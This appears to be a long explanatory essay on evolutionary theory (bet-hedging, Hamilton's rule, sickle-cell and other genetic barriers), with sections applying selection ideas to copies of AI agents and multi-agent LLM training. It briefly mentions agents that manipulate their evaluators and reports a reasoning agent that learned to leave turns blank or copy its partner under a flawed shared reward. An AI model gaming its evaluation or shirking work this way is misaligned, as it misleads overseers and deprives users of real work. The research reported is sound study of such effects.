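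This result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If the environment were drawn independently for each copy, good and bad luck would average out within every generation. The lineage would then grow by a factor of *m*(0.8*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)) each generation, which is highest when *f* is 1, so what is best for the copy would also be best for the lineage.

It also depends on how fitness is measured. In *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) treat probability matching as bad for the individual and good for the group, but they note that Grafen interprets such cases differently, using another measure of fitness. On the measure described in the previous section, an animal's offspring count for more when the rest of the population is doing badly. In a matching lineage with *m* at 2, the average number of offspring is 1.6 when the environment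 rewards A and 0.4 when it rewards B. A copy that chooses A therefore has a relative fitness of 0.8 × 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1, and one that chooses B has 0.2 × 2 ÷ 0.4 = 1. Neither could do better by switching. The copies that choose B do worse only if we count expected offspring without adjusting for how the rest of the population does.

### Bet-hedging in desert plants

Biologists call a strategy *bet-hedging* if it makes fitness less variable but lowers its average. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* applies this definition to seeds, and *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* describes seed dormancy as the best-studied example in plants. Theorists predicted in the 1960s that where good and bad years come at random, a plant's descendants would multiply faster if some of its seeds stayed dormant in the soil.

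Suppose half of all years are wet. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, so it averages two. A dormant seed survives to the next year, so it counts as one. If every seed germinates, the first dry year ends the lineage. If a share *g* germinates, the lineage multiplies by 1 + 3*g* in a wet year and by 1 − *g* in a dry year. It grows fastest when *g* is one-third. It then doubles in a wet year and loses a third in a dry year, so it grows by a third over one wet year and one dry year. Two-thirds of the seeds stay dormant, even though each would leave twice as many seeds on average by germinating.

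*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* calls delayed germination the classic example of bet-hedging and reports that earlier work had clearly demonstrated it in these plants. Some plants also spread the risk within a single year. In the Minqin desert in north-western China, strong winds in spring and early summer bury young shrubs or strip away the sand around them. *The Bet-Hedging Strategies for Seedling Emergence of Calligonum mongolicum* reports that about 40% of one shrub's seedlings emerged in spring and another 7% in late summer or early autumn. Bet-hedging predicts this pattern, but the timing alone doesn't show that the late seedlings benefit the lineage. To show that, researchers would need to compare the survival of early and late seedlings over several years with different winds.

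### Copies of an AI agent

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the same model to copies of an AI agent. Action A now means completing an assigned task, and action B means following a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. For example, an assistant might have to choose between sending a document and withholding it because the recipient may not be authorised to see it. Developers may carry forward the copies that earned a reward in training, customers may give the next job to the copy that did the last one well, and a platform may cut off a copy that breaks a rule.

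They measure a policy's shortfall by its *growth regret*, the difference between the best possible growth rate and the one that the policy achieves. If the environment rewards the task with frequency *p*, subtracting *G*(*f*) from *G*(*p*) cancels log *m* and leaves

regret = *p* log(*p* ÷ *f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *f*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.9, the regret is 0.044 per generation in natural logarithms, so after 100 generations the lineage will be about 1% as large as one whose *f* equals *p*. If *f* is 1, the regret is infinite.

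If developers select an agent only in a test environment, where an automatic scorer checks whether it completed the task, the agent should evolve to complete the task every time. Its lineage will then die out the first time users reward conduct instead, provided the same judgment applies to every copy. A platform-wide rule creates this shared risk, whereas customers who each judge their own copy do not. When the risk is shared in only some generations, the best policy is a compromise. With *p* at 0.8, the best share of copies on the task is 0.88 if the risk is shared in half of all generations, and 0.97 if it is shared in a tenth.

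Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in 144 situations with different stakes. Some learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and took each action with its predicted probability of being rewarded. Others learned by REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Both kinds of network received the same information. After 20,000 generations, the prediction network that kept training on its whole history had a regret of 0.0011. The REINFORCE networks had regrets of 1.1 and 1.3, which were still rising because the networks were approaching the policy of always taking whichever action earned a reward more often. That policy is best for a single copy but would be fatal for a lineage whose copies share the same risks.

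Memory mattered too. A prediction network that trained only on the newest observation never came close to matching, and its regret stayed at 0.13. The researchers then moved the networks to an environment that rewarded only the task, and measured how often they broke rules that users had never rewarded them for breaking. The prediction network with a full history broke these rules 12% of the time after about 21 encounters with each situation. Those without one did so more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters.

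This design nearly guarantees that prediction matches reward frequency, because the network is trained to output the probability it then acts on. The experiment is better evidence about the REINFORCE networks, where it shows that training on each copy's own reward leads towards the copy's optimum, even when that would ruin the lineage. We should therefore expect probability matching mainly where people keep or discard whole copies, not as a general result of gradient descent.

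The model also has limits, most of which Brennan and colleagues state themselves:

- **Failure has to be total.** If a copy that wrongly takes the task action still leaves 10% of its usual number of copies, the best share rises from 0.8 to 0.889. If it leaves 20% or more, always choosing the task is best.
- **The lineage has to be large.** With only ten copies and *f* at 0.8, there is an 11% chance that all ten choose the task in the same generation.
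- **Copies cannot influence their judges.** The model leaves out agents that manipulate the evaluation, and it gives them no third option, such as asking for clarification.
- **The evidence comes from small networks.** Whether language models show the same behaviour is still an open question.

### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

An allele can also spread by making its bearers help their relatives, as in the case of the sterile worker bees. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that an allele for helping will spread if

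*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a bird gives up one chick, which lets its full sibling raise three more. Then *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so the allele spreads. Counting copies of a rare allele gives the same answer. The helper's own chick would have had a one-half chance of inheriting the allele, and each of the sibling's three extra chicks has a one-quarter chance of carrying it, so helping replaces half a copy with three-quarters of a copy on average. If the two birds were half-siblings, *rb* would be only 0.75 and the allele would decline.

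By its own offspring count the helper has lost a chick. By its inclusive fitness it has gained the equivalent of half a chick. The case for using inclusive fitness as the yardstick rests on two conditions that Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, set for any quantity that natural selection could lead organisms to maximise:

1. The organism must have full control over the quantity.
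2. Selection must favour genes that increase it.

An organism's total number of offspring fails the control condition, because it includes young that the organism could raise only with others' help. Levin and Grafen (2019) point out in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that an animal would have to change its partners' genes to control that number. They accept that offspring number correctly predicts changes in allele frequency in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does, but argue that an animal cannot look designed to maximise something outside its control.

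The biologists Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have argued, however, that inclusive fitness gives absurd results. The queen of a higher termite colony cannot reproduce without workers, so if inclusive fitness leaves out all offspring that result from others' help, hers is zero, and selection should never favour becoming a queen. They proposed a replacement, *folk inclusive fitness*, which adds the effects of help received to the effects of help given.

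Wild and West reply that inclusive fitness leaves out only the help that departs from the population average, so the normal level of help remains part of the background against which a queen's choice is judged. They also show that folk inclusive fitness counts some offspring twice. Suppose an allele makes its bearer give up two offspring so that its full siblings have three more between them. Hamilton's rule gives a net effect of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the allele declines. Folk inclusive fitness adds 1.5 for the help the bearer gives and another 1.5 for the help it can expect to receive, since each sibling has an even chance of carrying the allele. This gives 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1, which wrongly predicts that the allele will spread.

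Fromhage and Jennions knew about the double counting and addressed it by comparing the animal's score with the score it would have had if it alone had not helped. Wild and West argue that this comparison merely cancels the double counting, so the method gives the same predictions as inclusive fitness. Their sibling example supports this argument and leaves little reason to replace inclusive fitness.

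Even when measured by inclusive fitness, though, selection can leave some individuals much worse off than others. Wild and West consider a colony of one queen and one worker with a relatedness of 1/2. The queen has *n* offspring with the worker's help, and the worker's share of the benefit is *n*/2. If they swapped roles, the worker would gain *n* and lose *n*/2, so she would be better off as the queen. Whether she is below her individual optimum depends on whether she could have become the queen.

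### Is there one goal for every individual?

Hamilton's rule in its simple form assumes that fitness effects add up, so that one animal's help raises another's number of offspring by the same amount whatever else either animal does. If two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one, it is unclear how much of the surplus to credit to each. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that inclusive fitness is then hard to define, and that predicting the spread of an allele may require knowing how common it already is.

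In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) asked whether some other goal would work in general. Their model population lives in many small patches, each with a fixed number of adults. Some offspring compete for a place in their home patch, while others leave for another patch. A rare mutant spreads if its *invasion fitness*, the growth rate of its lineage, is high enough. They asked what individuals would seem to be maximising once no possible mutant could invade.

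They tried two goals from the biological literature, and neither matched the evolved behaviour in every case. They concluded that no simple and general goal for individuals emerges, because invasion fitness depends on several generations. Help given today changes how many relatives will live in the patch later, which changes both who will benefit from future help and who will compete for the same places. A goal that concerns only the individual's present interactions can miss these effects.

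There is an exception when selection is weak, meaning that the types differ only slightly in their success. Relatedness within a patch is then almost the same as if all types did equally well, so we can calculate it without knowing which behaviour is spreading. In one version of the model, with *N* adults per patch and a share *d* of offspring leaving home, it is

*r* = (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *d* + *Nd*)

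With ten adults per patch, relatedness is 0.47 if a tenth of the offspring leave and 0.09 if half of them do.

Under weak selection, individuals behave as if they were maximising a weighted sum of three things: their own payoff, the payoff they would get if everyone in the group did the same (which Lehmann and colleagues call Kantian morality), and the difference between their payoff and their neighbours'. When an animal decides how much to take from a shared food supply, its own payoff favours taking more, but the Kantian term favours restraint, because the food would run out if every animal were greedy. The comparison with neighbours also favours taking more, because well-fed neighbours will compete for the same breeding places. As in the hawk-dove game, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but the animals do not act as if only their own payoffs mattered.

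The negative result matters less the more often selection is weak. Wild and West argue that selection is usually weak when a population is near an optimum, because the remaining variants make little difference. They also argue that large differences, such as those between termite castes, probably evolved in small steps. Levin and Grafen add that they found inclusive fitness maximisation, in separate formal work, in situations where earlier authors had not. Inclusive fitness is therefore a sensible first measure for a long-established social trait. It is less reliable for a new mutation with a large effect, or when the benefits of cooperation depend heavily on what both partners do.

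### Agents trained on a team's reward

Developers can train several language models, or copies of one model in different roles, to produce an answer together. The usual reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and every role receives it. Training then improves the team's score, which may require behaviour that doesn't maximise each member's individual score.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) illustrates the difference with two agents that answer the same question. A router submits agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer 20% of the time. If only agent 2 is right, the team earns a point 20% of the time, and agent 1 receives that point too, despite its wrong answer. Over many questions, the shared reward still pushes each agent towards what helps the team, but it is noisy because it includes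 the other agents' luck.

Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router submits would train each agent for its own success. If both agents are right, agent 1 then receives an average reward of 0.8, although the team would have done just as well without it. This gives it an incentive to get its own answer submitted in place of an equally good partner's. A third option is to subtract from the reward an estimate of what the team would have received without the agent. With nine agents, this kind of reward led to faster learning than a plain shared reward, but with three agents Ben-Gal and Tong found no clear difference.

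A shared reward can still be enough to train a useful team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine copies of one model without estimating any copy's contribution. The groups' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

In one experiment in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a generator wrote a solution to a maths problem, and an evaluator either accepted it or sent it back for another try. Both received a reward if the final answer was right. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and separately trained weights for each role, the team solved 57.6% of the problems, compared with 49.9% for the same model trained alone. Yet the generator's first attempts were less accurate than the answers of the model trained alone.

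Much of that weakness was part of the team's strategy. The generator had learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right. Its other first attempts hit the length limit, and the evaluator had learned to send these back for the generator to complete. The generator's behaviour suits a team that allows second attempts, even though it looks poorly trained when judged on its first.

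A shared reward may not fully explain why individual systems perform worse. Zeng and colleagues tested a different set-up, in which three voters each answered the problem and another model chose or combined their answers. A voter with a wrong answer still received a reward whenever the team was right, and the voters ended up less accurate than the model trained alone. When the researchers instead rewarded each voter for its own answer, the gap narrowed late in training but did not disappear, so the shared reward could explain only part of it. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences are uncertain.

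A team member can also do badly without benefit to the team. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which one agent planned and the other carried out the reasoning. After training on a shared reward, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or copied the planner, and the pair's score on a set of maths problems fell slightly, from 75.0 to 74.4. The agent's laziness was partly caused by a formula that divided each turn's contribution to learning by the number of turns, so a two-turn success counted twice as much per turn as a four-turn success. This favoured short exchanges in which one agent did little. Removing the division, and adding rewards for influential steps and useful restarts, raised the score to 78.4. The laziness therefore came at least partly from a faulty training method, and it did not help the team whose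 success the developers were rewarding.

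## Check for genetic barriers

A *genetic barrier* is a feature of how organisms inherit genes, or of which variants exist, that leaves many individuals without the best available trait even when selection favours individual reproduction. The best trait here is the one that gives a single organism the highest expected number of its own offspring.

### Heterozygote advantage

Sometimes the fittest organisms are heterozygotes, which carry two different alleles of a gene and so cannot breed true. In the sickle-cell example, heterozygotes have one normal allele (A) and one sickle allele (S) of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Where malaria is common, AS people do better than AA people, who lack their protection against malaria, and SS people, who have sickle-cell anaemia.

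Let the fitness of AS people be 1, that of AA people 1 − *s* and that of SS people 1 − *t*, and let *q* be the frequency of S. If people mate at random, a copy of A shares a body with another A with probability 1 − *q*, so copies of A have an average fitness of 1 − *s*(1 − *q*). Copies of S have an average fitness of 1 − *tq*. When S is rare, nearly all its copies are in AS people, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more copies end up in SS people. The two averages are equal when *s*(1 − *q*) = *tq*, which gives

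*q* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *t*)

Mean fitness at that point is 1 − *st* ÷ (*s* + *t*).

If, for illustration, *s* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.9, then *q* is 0.1 and mean fitness is 0.91. Of every 100 newborns, 81 are AA, 18 are AS and one is SS, so 82 lack the best genotype, AS. Other values of *s* and *t* would change that figure, but at least half of newborns would always lack AS, because random mating with two alleles produces at most 50% heterozygotes.

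Researchers have used hospital data and surveys to measure the real losses in fitness. *Resistance to malaria in humans* (Hedrick, 2012) uses a Gambian study in which 7 of 619 children with severe malaria were AS (carriers of one sickle-cell allele), compared with 66 of 510 children with milder illness. The odds of being AS were about 8% as high among the severe cases, an odds ratio of 0.08. If malaria would kill a share *m* of children without this protection, AS improves survival by roughly *m* × (1 − odds ratio), which is 0.09 when *m* is 0.1. *The indirect health effects of malaria* (Uyoga, Macharia and colleagues, 2019) reports an odds ratio of 0.26 in Kenya for a broader outcome, admission to hospital with malaria.

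Having two S alleles is much more harmful. *Child mortality from sickle cell disease in Nigeria* (Nnodu, Oron and colleagues, 2021) analysed tests on 11,186 young children. S had a frequency of 11%, and 19.7% of the children were AS, so about four in five lacked the genotype that does best where malaria is common. An estimated 1.2% of newborns are SS. Among children born with sickle-cell disease between 2003 and 2013, about 490 in 1,000 died before age five, four times the rate among AA children. The estimate is very uncertain (270 to 700 in 1,000) because the survey could test only living children, and the researchers had to infer the genotypes of older siblings, including those who had died.

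Heterozygote advantage cannot maintain two alleles in organisms with a single copy of each gene, such as bacteria. Inbreeding weakens it by producing fewer heterozygotes. Ruzicka, Zwoinska and colleagues, in *A century of theories of balancing selection*, give the condition for keeping both alleles under weak selection as *Fs* < *t* < *s* ÷ *F*. Here *s* and *t* are the fitness reductions of the two homozygotes relative to the heterozygote, and the inbreeding coefficient *F* runs from 0 for random mating to 1 for complete inbreeding. If *F* is 0.5, selection keeps both alleles only when the larger reduction is less than twice the smaller.

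Nobody knows how many genes have heterozygote advantage. Ruzicka and colleagues say that even the share of genes under balancing selection, the wider category of selection that maintains more than one allele, could be closer to 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Genome scans have found hundreds of candidates, most of which need further testing. But a few such genes could still matter, because one can contribute as much variation in survival or fertility as hundreds of genes at which selection only removes new harmful mutations.

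There is also a reason to expect heterozygote advantage during rapid adaptation. Suppose an animal's legs are 10 millimetres too short and a new allele adds 8 millimetres per copy. One copy leaves the legs 2 millimetres too short, but two copies make them 6 millimetres too long. Selection will then keep both alleles until a mutation arises that gives a better length when inherited from both parents.

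### Pleiotropy and linkage

A pleiotropic allele affects several traits, and its spread depends on its combined effect on fitness. If an allele raises a male's mating success by 10% and lowers his survival by 6%, it multiplies his fitness by 1.10 × 0.94 = 1.034. The allele can therefore spread even though males that carry it die younger. Pleiotropy is a genetic barrier here only if some feasible allele would raise mating success as much while lowering survival less. If no such allele is feasible, the shorter life is part of the individual optimum.

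Soay sheep, which live wild on the Scottish islands of St Kilda, show how pleiotropy can lead to heterozygote advantage. One allele of the *RXFP2* gene gives rams larger horns and more offspring, and another gives them smaller horns and better survival. Rams with one copy of each survive and reproduce well and have the highest overall fitness, but many of their sons inherit two copies of the same allele.

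Linkage has a similar effect when the harm and the benefit come from different genes. Alleles close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, so a harmful allele can spread because it sits beside a useful one. If recombination separates them with probability *r* in each generation, the chance that they are still together after *n* generations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 0.001, half the pairs would still be intact after about 690 generations. If the useful allele adds 3% to fitness and the harmful one subtracts 1%, the pair gains about 2% per generation while it is rare, enough for a roughly 900,000-fold increase over 690 generations.

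Some chromosomes have long blocks that hardly recombine. In the ruff, a wading bird, one such block is a flipped stretch of about 4.5 million DNA letters. Males with one flipped copy look and court differently from territorial males, which gives them another way to find mates. But the flip also breaks an essential gene, and embryos with two flipped copies die. Ruzicka and colleagues list the ruff's three types of male as an example of variation that balancing selection maintains.

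### Meiotic drive

An allele in a heterozygote normally has a 50% chance of entering any given egg or sperm. A meiotic driver is a selfish genetic element that enters more than half of a heterozygote's eggs or sperm, so it can spread even if it harms the organisms that carry it.

In a standard model, one copy of the driver does no harm, two copies reduce fitness by *s*, and a heterozygote passes on the driver with probability (1 + *c*) ÷ 2. If *s* is less than *c*, the driver spreads to every member of the population. Each then has a fitness of 1 − *s*, although each would do better without the driver. If *s* is greater than *c*, the driver settles at a frequency of *c* ÷ *s*. For example, a driver that enters 60% of a heterozygote's eggs or sperm (*c* = 0.2) and halves the fitness of organisms with two copies (*s* = 0.5) reaches a frequency of 40%. About 16% of newborns then have two copies.

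In 2008, Lila Fishman and Arpiar Saunders measured the effects of a driving allele in the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*. In crosses within the species, plants with one copy of the allele passed it to 58% of their offspring through their eggs. In hybrids with a related species, the figure was 98%. Plants with two copies produced less viable pollen, which probably helps to stop the allele from spreading to the whole population. These plants are below their individual optimum because biased transmission helped the allele spread even though it harms their pollen.

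### Differences too small for selection

Chance also affects which alleles spread, through random changes called genetic drift. In a population whose members carry two copies of each gene, each generation is in effect a sample of 2*N* gene copies from the one before, where *N* is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift, and it is usually smaller than the actual number of adults.

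In a population of *N* organisms with two copies of each gene, selection has little influence on an allele if each copy adds much less than 1 ÷ (2*N*) to fitness. For organisms with one copy of each gene, *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on natural selection and agency, puts the limit at 1 ÷ *N*. The two-copy limit comes from comparing selection with random sampling. Sampling changes an allele's frequency *p* with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (2*N*) per generation. Over 2*N* generations, this typically shifts the frequency by about the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), enough to eliminate many alleles or make them universal. If each copy adds *s* to fitness, selection raises the frequency by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, or about 2*Ns* × *p*(1 − *p*) over the same period.

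The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the probability that a single new copy of an allele will eventually take over:

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

A new allele with no effect on fitness has a 1 ÷ (2*N*) chance of taking over a population of *N* individuals. In a population of 10,000, an allele that adds 0.1% to fitness per copy is 40 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and an allele that costs 0.1% has practically no chance. In a population of 100, the beneficial allele is only 1.2 times as likely as a neutral one to take over, and the harmful allele is still 0.8 times as likely. A small population can therefore accumulate many slightly harmful alleles that selection would remove from a large one.

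Drift can also upset a balance that selection would otherwise maintain. *1LocusSim a mobile-friendly simulator for teaching population genetics* reports simulations of the sickle-cell case with 10,000 individuals and an expected frequency of 0.13 for S. When two copies of S reduced fitness by 10%, the average frequency was 0.126. When they reduced it by 1%, and the heterozygote's advantage was proportionally smaller, the average was 0.046 and the runs differed widely. Both effects were larger than 1 ÷ (2*N*), but chance can easily eliminate a rare allele even when selection favours it.

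### Mutation-tolerant types

A type that reproduces quickly can lose to a slower one if mutations damage too many of its offspring. For example, suppose a fast asexual type leaves three offspring each generation and a slow one leaves two. Each newborn has *U* new mutations on average. Each mutation has a 90% chance of making a fast newborn sterile and a 30% chance of making a slow one sterile. If mutations occur independently, the fast type multiplies by 3 × e^(−0.9*U*) per generation and the slow type by 2 × e^(−0.3*U*).

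When *U* is 0.2, the fast type multiplies by 2.5 and the slow type by 1.9. When *U* is 1, the figures are 1.2 and 1.5, so the slow type takes over, even though an undamaged member of the fast type still leaves more offspring.

In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues experimented with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one always won once the rate was high enough.

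They called this "survival of the flattest". If we picture fitness as the height of a landscape, the slower programs occupied lower but flatter ground, where a mutation changed fitness less. The slower programs were suboptimal if we count the copies each one made, but not if we measure how fast their lineages grew, because more of their copies worked. The effect requires a high mutation rate, so it is a more plausible explanation for an RNA virus than for most animals.

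### Fitness valleys

A better design may require several changes that are harmful separately. Suppose two mutations together raise fitness by 1%, but either one alone lowers it by 1%. Consider a population of a million asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, where each mutation occurs once in 100 million births. Selection keeps removing the single mutants, so there are only about two of them at any time. The double mutant therefore arises about once in 50 million generations. It has only about a 2% chance of taking over each time it arises, so the average wait for one that succeeds would be around 2.5 billion generations. If a single mutation provided the same benefit, the wait would be about 5,000 generations.

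In sexual organisms, recombination can bring the two mutations together sooner, but it can also separate them again, as in Moran's two-gene model.

The sickle allele and alpha-thalassaemia, another inherited blood condition, provide a measured example of a valley. People normally have two alpha-globin genes on each chromosome, and a common thalassaemia deletion removes one of them. Either the deletion or a single S allele protects against malaria, but much of the protection disappears when people have both. Hedrick estimates the relative fitness of each combination from death rates in Kenya. It is zero for SS people in every case, and for the others it is:

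| Chromosomes with the deletion | AA | AS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 1 |
| One | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.55 |

If everyone has the deletion on both chromosomes, fitness is 0.70. A person who also has one S allele has a fitness of 0.55, and an AA person with one normal chromosome has a fitness of 0.68. Selection would therefore remove either change if it arose alone, even though the two together would raise fitness to 0.91.

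The outcome can then depend on the population's history. In Hedrick's calculations, S starts at a frequency of 1%. Both variants persist if the deletion starts at 55%, but if it starts at 65%, it takes over and S disappears.

### Hammerstein's streetcar theory

In 1996 the biologist Peter Hammerstein argued that genetic barriers are often temporary. According to Birch, Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. Genetic details determine the early stops, but new mutations can remove a barrier and let the population move on. At the final stop, each organism's behaviour is the best response to what the others do.

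The sickle-cell balance could be one of the early stops. A third haemoglobin allele, C, also protects against malaria, and people with two copies are much healthier than people with two copies of S. From data collected in Burkina Faso, Hedrick estimates these relative fitnesses:

| AA | AC | AS | CC | SC | SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

With only A and S present, S settles at a frequency of 12% and the population's mean fitness is about 0.875. If C then appears, most of its first bearers are AC and a few are SC, with an average fitness of about 0.887. This small advantage is enough for C to spread. Hedrick calculates that C, starting at 1%, would replace both A and S in about 5,000 years. Everyone would then be CC, the fittest of the six genotypes, which breeds true. He estimates that mean fitness would rise by about 11%.

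This supports Hammerstein's argument, but in practice S dominates in many malarial regions while C is confined to a much smaller area (Gonçalves, Gupta and Penman, 2016, *Sickle haemoglobin, haemoglobin C and malaria mortality feedbacks*). One proposed reason is that a single copy of C protects less than a single copy of S. That would hinder C while it is rare, because almost everyone who carries a rare allele has only one copy.

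*Novel Insights Into the Protective Role of Hemoglobin S and C* reports evidence from Burkina Faso that fits this explanation. Compared with AA people, AS people had much lower odds of carrying malaria parasites (odds ratio 0.27), and people with either CC or SC had even lower odds (0.04). AC people showed no sign of protection. The study measured infection rather than death, so C could still help AC people survive malaria, as Hedrick's estimates suggest.

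### Gene duplication and the dispute over immune genes

Gene duplication can also overcome the barrier created by heterozygote advantage. If both alleles end up side by side on one chromosome, an organism that inherits that chromosome from both parents has both alleles and passes both to its offspring.

This has happened in the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. Some insecticides block an enzyme that the mosquito's nerves need. One allele makes the enzyme resistant to them but greatly reduces the mosquito's fitness when no insecticide is present. In 2015 Assogba and colleagues reported in *An ace-1 gene duplication resorbs the fitness cost associated with resistance in Anopheles gambiae* that a chromosome with one resistant and one susceptible copy of the gene had spread through West Africa. It gives less resistance than the resistant allele alone but causes almost none of the fitness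 loss.

The same possibility is central to a recent dispute over the major histocompatibility complex (MHC). MHC genes encode proteins that display fragments of pathogens to immune cells, and they are the most variable genes in jawed vertebrates. Heterozygotes may resist more pathogens because they can display a wider range of fragments. In 2024, Mattias Siljestam and Claus Rueffler published models in which this advantage alone could maintain more than 100 alleles.

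Cherry makes two objections in *Heterozygote advantage cannot explain MHC diversity*. The first is that the models adjust one parameter, the condition of an animal unaffected by pathogens, whenever the number or virulence of pathogens changes. This keeps the fitness of the best homozygotes within a range that favours diversity. Without the adjustment, changing the number of pathogens from eight to seven or nine removes most of the diversity.

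The second objection is that gene duplication would remove the heterozygote's advantage. In simulations where duplications arose once in a billion gametes, chromosomes with two MHC genes took over in all 10,000 runs, after a median of about 139,000 generations, and diversity then collapsed. MHC genes have existed for hundreds of millions of years, and most species already have several copies.

One reviewer replied that the original model was only a proof of principle and that the adjustment kept survival rates realistic. The reviewer added that the result might be less fragile with fewer and less virulent pathogens. Cherry answered that with three pathogens, adding or removing one still reduced the effective number of alleles to one or two. A second reviewer found the reanalysis convincing.

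Cherry's case against heterozygote advantage as the sole explanation is strong, because a change in the number of pathogens would not automatically alter an unaffected animal's condition. The duplication argument is less certain, because displaying too many fragments may make the immune system attack the body. When Cherry made an overly wide range lethal, high diversity persisted in 81 of 100 runs that started with a narrow range. Cherry suggests that some other force maintains the diversity, and that heterozygote advantage may evolve as a result. One candidate is an advantage for rare alleles, which could arise, for instance, because an animal with a rare allele shares fewer weaknesses with the animals that infect it.

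Evidence that particular MHC alleles protect people is also hard to reproduce. Hedrick treats the allele HLA-B53 as protective against malaria, but *Insights into malaria susceptibility using genome-wide data on 17,000 individuals* (Band, Le and colleagues, 2019) found that previously reported associations with MHC genes did not replicate.

### When there is too little time

A mutation that could remove a barrier has to arise, survive drift while it is rare and then spread, all before selection on the trait changes.

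C has probably not had enough time to replace S, which would take 5,000 years. Hedrick cites age estimates of about 1,400 years for S in eastern Senegal and 2,800 years for C. The benefit of S may also depend on which malaria parasites are common. Band, Leffler and colleagues (2021), in *Malaria protection due to sickle haemoglobin depends on parasite genotype*, studied severe malaria in Gambian and Kenyan children. S reduced the risk by about 99% against parasites without three particular genetic variants. Against parasites with all three, the estimated reduction was only 17%, and the data were consistent with no protection. These estimates are based on only 49 severe cases in children with S, but they suggest that the parasites could change the harms and benefits of S before C or a duplication has time to replace it.

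## Check for limits in the architecture and the training method

Genetic barriers do not apply to neural networks, but a network can still miss its individual optimum, even if developers have specified exactly the objective they want and the environment never changes. Here the individual is a single trained model, judged by its own expected loss or reward.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training almost never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the architecture, the data and the search for good weights each add some error. They call the common belief that it does the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption".

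### Three gaps between the optimum and the trained model

It helps to separate three functions: the best possible function, which has the lowest expected loss of any function; the best function that the architecture can represent with some setting of its weights; and the function that training returns.

The *excess risk* is the difference in loss between the best possible function and the one that training returns. It is the sum of three errors. *Approximation error* is the gap between the best possible function and the best one the architecture can represent. *Estimation error* is the loss added by fitting a sample of cases instead of all cases. *Optimisation error* is the difference in loss between the best fit to the sample and the function that training returns.

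For example, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Let *x* be the speed as a fraction of the car's top speed, and measure distance as a fraction of the braking distance from top speed, so that the true rule is *x*². A model that can only multiply *x* by a weight *w* has an expected squared error, if all speeds are equally common, of

1/5 − *w*/2 + *w*²/3

The expected error is lowest when *w* is 0.75, where it equals 0.0125. The true rule has no error, so 0.0125 is the approximation error. Suppose the only training example is a car at top speed. The weight that fits it perfectly is 1, which has an expected error of 0.0333 over all speeds, so the estimation error is 0.0208. If training starts with *w* at 0 and time runs out when *w* has reached only 0.3, the expected error is 0.08, and the remaining 0.0467 is optimisation error.

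| Gap | In the example | More capacity | More data | More search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.0125 | Shrinks it | No effect | No effect |
| Estimation error | 0.0208 | Often enlarges it if the data stay the same | Shrinks it | No effect |
| Optimisation error | 0.0467 | Can go either way | Can go either way | Brings the model closer to the best fit to the sample |

More capacity can increase the estimation error because a more flexible model has more ways to fit the same data. A model that can also square or cube its input could represent the true rule, but *x*, *x*² and *x*³ all fit a single example at top speed equally well.

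More search does not always reduce the expected error either. The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or more. If training in the example stops when *w* is 0.9, the expected error is 0.02, which is lower than the 0.0333 from the perfect fit. This is one reason developers sometimes stop training early.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

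Most large language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can receive information from itself and earlier positions. The number of layers stays the same however hard the question is, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.

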